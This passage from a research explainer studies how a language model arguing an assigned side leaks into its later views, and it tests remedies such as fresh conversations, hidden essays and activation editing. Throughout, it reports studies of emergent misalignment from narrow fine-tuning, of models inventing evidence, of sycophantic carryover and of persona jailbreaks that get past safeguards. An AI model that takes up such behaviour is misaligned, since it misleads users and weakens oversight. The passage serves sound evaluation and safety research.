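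Such training can change a model's behaviour without disrupting how it represents honesty. The researchers had identified a direction in the original Llama model's activations that corresponded to honesty. When they pushed the misaligned model's activations in that direction, its honesty score rose to between 74.6% and 79.4%, above the original model's score. A model trained on one-sided essays might likewise keep much of its earlier understanding of a question but answer it differently.

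The spread is also uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow fine-tuning changed answers to some test questions much more than others. They could partly predict which answers would change most from the model's activations before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also shifted activations in overlapping ways on the training prompts and the test questions, so the change was not confined to the training task. Training a model to write essays in favour of a congestion charge might therefore change its views on parking fees but barely affect its views on fuel duty. A test with questions only about fuel duty would miss the change.

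Researchers can look for such changes inside a model using persona vectors, which are directions in the residual stream that correspond to character traits, such as a tendency to flatter or to make things up. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how a persona vector can be extracted automatically from a plain description of a trait, then used to monitor, strengthen or suppress that trait. Comparing a model's position along these directions before and after debate training could reveal a growing tendency to invent evidence, even if the model's opinion of the charge stayed the same.

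Training on harmless opinions can also produce emergent misalignment, at least when the training presents them as the model's own. Such opinions are closer to an essay on transport policy than the bad advice or sabotage in most of these datasets. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed very unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions, whereas a model trained on popular tastes did not.

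### Naming the behaviour in the prompt

Tan and colleagues found that adding one sentence could prevent most of this spread. Before training on the insecure code, they added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When they removed the prompt after training, the model still wrote insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. The same prompt worked on the data about unusual tastes and on a dataset of answers that exploited flaws in their scoring. The researchers call the method inoculation prompting because it deliberately draws out the unwanted behaviour during training to reduce it later.

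Their explanation is that training changes a model most where the data differs from what the model would already produce. Insecure code is unexpected from a helpful assistant, so the model shifts towards being the kind of assistant that would write it. If the prompt already describes a malicious assistant, the code is expected, and training changes the model's general behaviour less. Anthropic's comparison with a child playing a bully in a school play rests on a similar idea.

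A prompt has to describe the behaviour to work. One that mentioned subtle errors in the code reduced the spread, but a very similar prompt that mentioned only writing code did not. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. A similar association between the name Alice and capital letters worked less well. A label such as "debater" might therefore inoculate a model that has already learned what debaters do, though not reliably.

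Two results from Tan and colleagues are relevant to assigned sides. The first concerns Betley and colleagues' finding that insecure code caused less misalignment when the user asked for it for educational purposes. Tan and colleagues conclude that this context works like an inoculation prompt. An essay request explains one-sided text in much the same way. In the second, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers, half of them in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, the model answered new questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When only the Spanish half had a prompt saying "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to answer in French by default.

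### What a label on the essay should do

These results suggest what would happen if each training essay came with an instruction naming its assigned side. The loss for an essay has two parts:

−ln p(essay | prompt) = −ln p(side | prompt) − ln p(wording | side, prompt).

The first part is large when the essay's side is unlikely given the prompt. Suppose the model would argue for the charge 30% of the time with no instruction. An essay in favour then contributes −ln 0.3 = 1.20. If the prompt tells the model to argue for the charge, the probability might rise to 99%, and the contribution would fall to 0.01. Training then puts almost no pressure on the model to change which side it prefers.

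A label that says only "you have been assigned this side" would do less if it doesn't name the side. The model would know that it was performing, but might still give each side a 50% chance, which leaves a contribution of 0.69. (All these probabilities are invented, and the size of the loss is only a rough guide to how far training will change a model's views.)

For the congestion charge, this reasoning leads to the following predictions:

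| Training essays | Predicted view in a fresh conversation |
|---|---|
| For the charge, without labels | More favourable |
| For the charge, with labels | Close to the original view |
| Both sides, without labels | Nearer to 50% on average, but often one-sided |
| Both sides, with labels only on essays for the charge | Less favourable |
| Both sides, all with labels | Close to the original view |

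These are inferences from experiments with code, languages and artistic tastes. The debate and persuasion studies don't test them, because they measured how the trained models performed while arguing. The row with labels on only one side has the closest precedent, in the Spanish and French experiment. It also describes a mistake that a developer could easily make, which is to label only the essays that seem extreme.

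Labels should have much less effect on the second part of the loss, which concerns how the essay argues. If the essays contain made-up statistics, an instruction to argue for the charge doesn't make those statistics predictable unless it also mentions them, so the model can still learn to invent statistics. A developer could therefore keep a model's opinion of the charge steady and still make its answers less accurate.

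Inoculation also may not remove the behaviour completely. Tan and colleagues found that some system prompts brought back misaligned answers in inoculated models, including "You write secure code", which seems to ask for the opposite. By analogy, a model trained on labelled essays might give its original view in a fresh conversation but lean towards the side it was trained to argue when a user mentions an essay or a debate. An experiment that tested only fresh conversations would miss this.

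Tan and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, but they cite work by Azarbal and colleagues (2025) suggesting that similar prompts can help in reinforcement learning. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained would make a good test, because both prompts led to the same fault-finding but only one asked for it. If inoculation works here, the critic told to attack should have learned fault-finding more as part of that role, and less as a general habit, than the "Honest Broker" did. Researchers could give both models correct maths solutions in fresh conversations, ask whether each solution is right, and count how often each model objects.

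## How can a sincere assessment be obtained after advocacy?

The simplest remedy is to ask the question in a new conversation, which removes the essay, the label naming the model as its author, the user's request and any campaigner's persona from the context window. An instruction to disregard the essay leaves them all there, and GPT-4o's ratings of Putin still followed its essays after such an instruction.

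Other remedies address only some of the causes. The table lists the effect on leakage we would expect from each remedy, based on how it works rather than on measurements.

| Remedy | Essay's arguments | Authorship | Clue to the user's view | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | Removes | Removes | Removes | Removes |
| Hiding the essay | Removes | Mostly removes | Keeps | May keep |
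| Crediting the essay to a stranger | Keeps | Removes | May keep | May weaken |
| Writing both sides | Balances | Balances | Weakens | Uncertain |
| Removing the commitment direction | Keeps | May weaken | Keeps | Keeps |
| Limiting drift from the default assistant | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | May weaken |

### Starting a fresh conversation

Temkit found that earlier verdicts changed a model's most common verdict in 15.3% of comparisons. At that rate, about 1,500 verdicts in a 10,000-item job would depend on the conversation. Temkit recommends a separate conversation for each item when a wrong verdict would have serious consequences. Separate conversations cost more because the provider can't reuse its processing of the shared text. If they cost too much, Temkit suggests using them only for items where the first word of the model's answer is uncertain.

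An easier option is to keep one conversation but mix items that deserve a "yes" with items that deserve a "no". Temkit tested this with three small models, each of which judged 21 items in a row with its earlier verdicts still in the context window. With mixed items, the verdicts didn't drift as the conversation went on, but they still differed from the verdicts in fresh conversations (d = 0.46). As in Temkit's main experiment, the direction of the difference is uncertain.

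When Temkit sorted the items from good to bad, the average difference was smaller (d = 0.07) and could have been due to chance. Mixing the items therefore prevented a trend within the conversation without restoring the baseline. Temkit also treats the growing number of "no" verdicts in the sorted list as drift, but an accurate judge would say "no" more often as the items got worse.

A fresh conversation can lose useful information. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) measured this loss on real chat logs with four models, including GPT-5.2. Another model, GPT-5, compared answers based on the whole conversation with answers based on a shortened one. Deleting everything before the latest message clearly lowered quality, although 36.4% of the later messages made sense without any earlier text.

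The user can ask about the congestion charge in a fresh conversation by restating the question in full, including the facts about the city and the scheme but leaving out the essay and the request for it. They also need to switch memory off. A fresh conversation still can't undo the effects of training.

### Hiding or relabelling the essay

An evaluator who can edit the transcript may prefer to keep the conversation and hide only the essay. Huang and colleagues tried three ways of shortening the history: replacing each of the model's earlier replies with a placeholder, replacing each one with a one-sentence summary, and keeping only the latest exchange. Summaries worked best and often beat the full transcript. Placeholders lowered quality slightly in the main test, where the earlier replies came from the original chat logs, but often did about as well as the full text when the replies were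 the model's own.

The best choice after assigned advocacy may be different, because only the placeholder removes the essay's arguments. A one-sentence summary would still state the essay's position, and keeping the latest exchange would keep the whole essay if the user asked for the model's view immediately afterwards.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether hiding earlier replies stops unwanted material from carrying over. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 responses for problems such as repeating an invented fact or reusing old code where it didn't belong. The three most common kinds of problem accounted for 96 of the flagged responses. For these 96, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. Haiku flagged none of the new answers. Some would probably have been clean on a second attempt anyway, but random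 variation is unlikely to explain a drop from 96 to zero.

The unrelated text led GPT-5.2 to apologise in one new answer for its earlier replies, which it called "unrelated garbage text". Strange filler could change a model's assessment in other ways, so a plain placeholder is probably safer.

Hiding replies can also remove material the model needs. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, studied 2,973 conversations in which a user revealed a task bit by bit. They replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. On tasks that a model either passed or failed, the change had these effects:

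| Original result | Conversations | Result reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 595 | 303 (50.9%) |
| Success | 1,329 | 195 (14.7%) |

Some of these reversals may be random. In a related test, Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time, then repeated 60 of the replacements that had made the most difference. Only 43 of the 60 had the same kind of effect in all three runs, even with the models on their least random setting.

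The effect also varied widely between tasks. Hiding replies raised scores by 0.223 when models had to call software functions but lowered them by 0.133 when they wrote code, perhaps because a program often builds on earlier drafts. Lengthening the placeholder to match the original replies made almost no difference, so shorter conversations don't explain the gains.

These tasks have answers that a program or formula can score, so they are better evidence about the drawbacks of hiding text than about its effect on opinions. Still, they support hiding as little as possible. When Li and colleagues replaced single replies in conversations that had gone badly, 57.6% of the replacements changed nothing. After assigned advocacy, the evaluator already knows which reply is likely to cause trouble and can hide only that one.

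When the essay is hidden, the model's context still includes the user's request for a case in favour of the charge, so any sycophantic carryover will remain. Hiding an earlier answer can also make a model more likely to change it. With all kinds of advice taken together, Gemma changed its first answer more often when Kumaran and colleagues hid that answer, so a user's hint might influence the model more once the essay is hidden.

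Relabelling keeps the essay but credits it to someone else. According to *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rate their own output more favourably than identical output attributed to another model. Relabelling should therefore reduce the part of leakage that comes from authorship. In the invented example of a 15-point shift, it would remove 5 points but leave the 10 that came from reading the text. A user can get much the same effect without a false label by pasting the text into a new conversation as "an essay".

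### Arguing both sides

The user can also ask the model to write the opposite case before giving its view. The first essay stays in the context window, but the context now includes arguments for the other side. Because the model wrote both cases at the user's request, the effects of authorship and deference should largely cancel too.

Prompting models to look for contrary evidence has helped in other tasks. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), eleven models had to discover a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers by proposing sequences and learning whether each one fitted. They tended to propose sequences that would confirm their current guess. Instructions to do things like consider counterexamples raised the average share of rules they discovered from 42% to 56%.

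A second essay, arguing the other side, may help less than a counterexample did in that game, because the essay contains only what the model could already produce, whereas the model received new information each time it proposed a sequence. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, asking models to consider why their opponent might win limited the growth of their overconfidence but didn't eliminate it.

A shorter prompt might also help. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) describes a test of anchoring in which models had to restate the initial number before making their own estimate. Anchoring fell on all five test questions, while additional reasoning did not help. The drop was small and could have been due to chance, and anchoring increased in DeepSeek-V3. The equivalent after an essay would be to ask the model which side it had to argue, and who chose that side, before asking for its rating.

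Reading both sides of a debate doesn't necessarily make a model's judgements more accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro made 196 judgements before and after reading a debate. It changed 5.1% of them from wrong to right and 5.6% from right to wrong, so its accuracy barely moved, from 91.8% to 91.3%. In some versions of the test, open-source models were far more accurate when the argument for the correct statement came first.

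The effect of order is hard to predict for a new model. The judge in Carro and colleagues' debates favoured the second speaker, while *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) found that reversing the order made no significant difference to confidence or agreement in moral debates between personas. The safest approach is to use both orders in separate conversations and average the ratings.

Writing both sides takes more time and text, and it can mislead on settled questions. Two equally polished essays on whether smoking causes cancer might make the model less certain than the evidence warrants. The user can check for this by comparing the new rating with the baseline and looking for a reason if it has moved towards the middle.

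### Editing the model's activations

Researchers with access to a model's weights can intervene while it processes the conversation. Armstrong does this by removing the commitment direction, the trace that an earlier yes-or-no answer leaves in the residual stream. Let h be the list of numbers for one token, u the commitment direction with a length of 1, and m the usual amount of that direction in ordinary text. The edit is

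h ← h − ((h · u) − m) u.

The term h · u is the amount of the direction that h contains. The edit replaces this amount with m and leaves the rest of h unchanged.

This damaged some models badly when Armstrong applied it to every token. In Gemma 2 27B, it multiplied perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 15.4. Most of the damage came from editing the first token, to which many models direct a large share of their attention. Armstrong then repeated the edit without touching that token in 19 instruction-tuned models:

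| Measure | Result when the first token was spared |
|---|---|
| Influence of the first answer that remained | At most 14% |
| Rise in perplexity | At most 1.3% in 18 models, 10% in Gemma 2 27B |
| Change in score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test | Between −3.5 and +1.3 points |
| Yes-or-no answers to separate questions that stayed the same | At least 90% in 16 models |

The last row shows a drawback that the general tests did not detect. Qwen3-4B kept only 66% of its answers to questions asked on their own, Qwen3-1.7B kept 60%, and the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B kept 78%. Even in models that mostly gave the same answers, the average change in log-odds ranged from 0.2 to 5.6. A change of 5.6 would raise a probability of 50% to more than 99%.

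The edit might make a model's ratings of the charge agree after essays on opposite sides, but at a level the unedited model would never have given. That would be a serious problem for anyone trying to recover the baseline. Armstrong calls the method an analysis tool and advises against deploying it without testing it on the intended task.

Lu and colleagues target the persona instead, with a method they call activation capping. It stops the activations from moving too far from the default assistant along the Assistant Axis:

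h ← h − v × min((h · v) − τ, 0).

The axis v again has a length of 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, the edit moves a model at 3 up to 5 and leaves a model at 7 unchanged. Lu and colleagues set this limit near the default assistant's typical position and applied it in 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80.

The limit cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to get around a model's safeguards. It did not lower overall performance on four tests covering instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. But Lu and colleagues used results on these same tests to choose the layers and the limit, so performance might drop on other tests.

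Activation capping could reduce leakage only if the model was still away from its default persona when it gave its assessment. How far the model is from that persona depends mostly on the latest message, so a plain question about the charge may already have returned it to the default. Capping would then change nothing, even if the essay's arguments were still influencing the answer.

Neither Armstrong nor Lu and colleagues tested their edits on assigned advocacy, so there is no evidence yet that either edit reduces leakage. Both edits require access to a model's internals, which ordinary users of a commercial chatbot don't have.

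### A test with a coin

An evaluator can measure leakage, and check whether a remedy reduces it, without any such access:

1. Switch memory off and ask for a rating of the charge from 0 to 100 in a fresh conversation. This is the baseline.
2. Clear the stored memory and switch it on. Toss a coin, then ask for an essay on the side it picks in a new conversation.
3. In the same conversation, tell the model to set the essay aside and ask for the rating again, in the same words.
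4. Ask for the rating in another fresh conversation.
5. Return to the point just after the essay, in a copy of the conversation without the rating. Ask for the opposite essay, then for the rating.

The evaluator repeats this many times and clears the memory between runs. Step 5 uses a copy because the model might otherwise stick to the rating it gave in step 3.

Suppose the coin picks each side 72 times and the average ratings are as follows. The numbers are invented, and the first two rows reuse the ratings from the earlier example.

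| When the model gave its rating | Coin picked "for" | Coin picked "against" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Same conversation, essay set aside | 55 | 30 | 25 |
| Fresh conversation, memory on | 43 | 37 | 6 |
| Same conversation, after both essays | 44 | 48 | −4 |

If single ratings vary as much as in the earlier example, two standard errors of the gap again come to 5 points, so the 25-point gap is clear evidence of leakage. Starting a fresh conversation reduces the gap to 6 points, which is still slightly more than chance would usually produce. The assistant may have stored something in memory about the essay or the later rating. If repeating the test with memory off throughout reduced the gap to 1 point, memory would be the likely cause.

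In the last row, the model argued both sides and the coin flip determined only which essay came first, so the gap measures the effect of order rather than of the assigned side. The gap of −4 suggests that the model leans towards the case it wrote last, but this could easily be chance. Averaging the two orders gives a rating of 46.

A user with a single decision to make can ask once in a fresh conversation with memory off, then ask for both cases in each of two more conversations, reversing the order in the second. If the model supports the charge in one order and opposes it in the other, the user should treat its verdict as undecided. One run in each order can't show whether the order or ordinary variation caused the difference, but either cause is a reason not to rely on the answer.

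### Would the model also ignore good arguments?

A remedy that makes a model ignore its essay could also make it ignore a good argument it found while writing. Judging remedies by how closely the rating returns to the baseline would favor such remedies, because one that kept the rating from ever changing would get a perfect score.

Comparing the ratings under each coin result avoids that problem. In the invented results, the average rating after both essays is 46, 6 points above the baseline. The arguments changed the model's assessment, but the essay order set by the coin flip made little difference. A model can therefore respond to reasons without leaning towards whichever side it had to argue.

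Low leakage alone still can't distinguish a fair model from one that ignores everything and always answers 40. To tell them apart, the evaluator can give the model a relevant new fact after the essay, in half of the conversations on each side. They might tell it that traffic fell by a fifth when a similar city introduced a charge. The model's responsiveness is then

responsiveness = mean(rating with the fact) − mean(rating without it).

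Suppose the fact raises the average rating by 12 points before the evaluator applies a remedy, and that each of two remedies cuts leakage from 25 points to 3. With the first remedy, the fact still raises the rating by 11 points. With the second, it raises the rating by only 2. The first remedy has removed most of the leakage at little cost, while the second has also made the model disregard useful evidence. (These numbers are invented too.)

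A fresh conversation should do well on this test if the user includes the new fact in the question. It would still leave out any good argument that appeared only in the essay. The user can copy that argument and the best reply to it into the new conversation and ask the model to weigh them.
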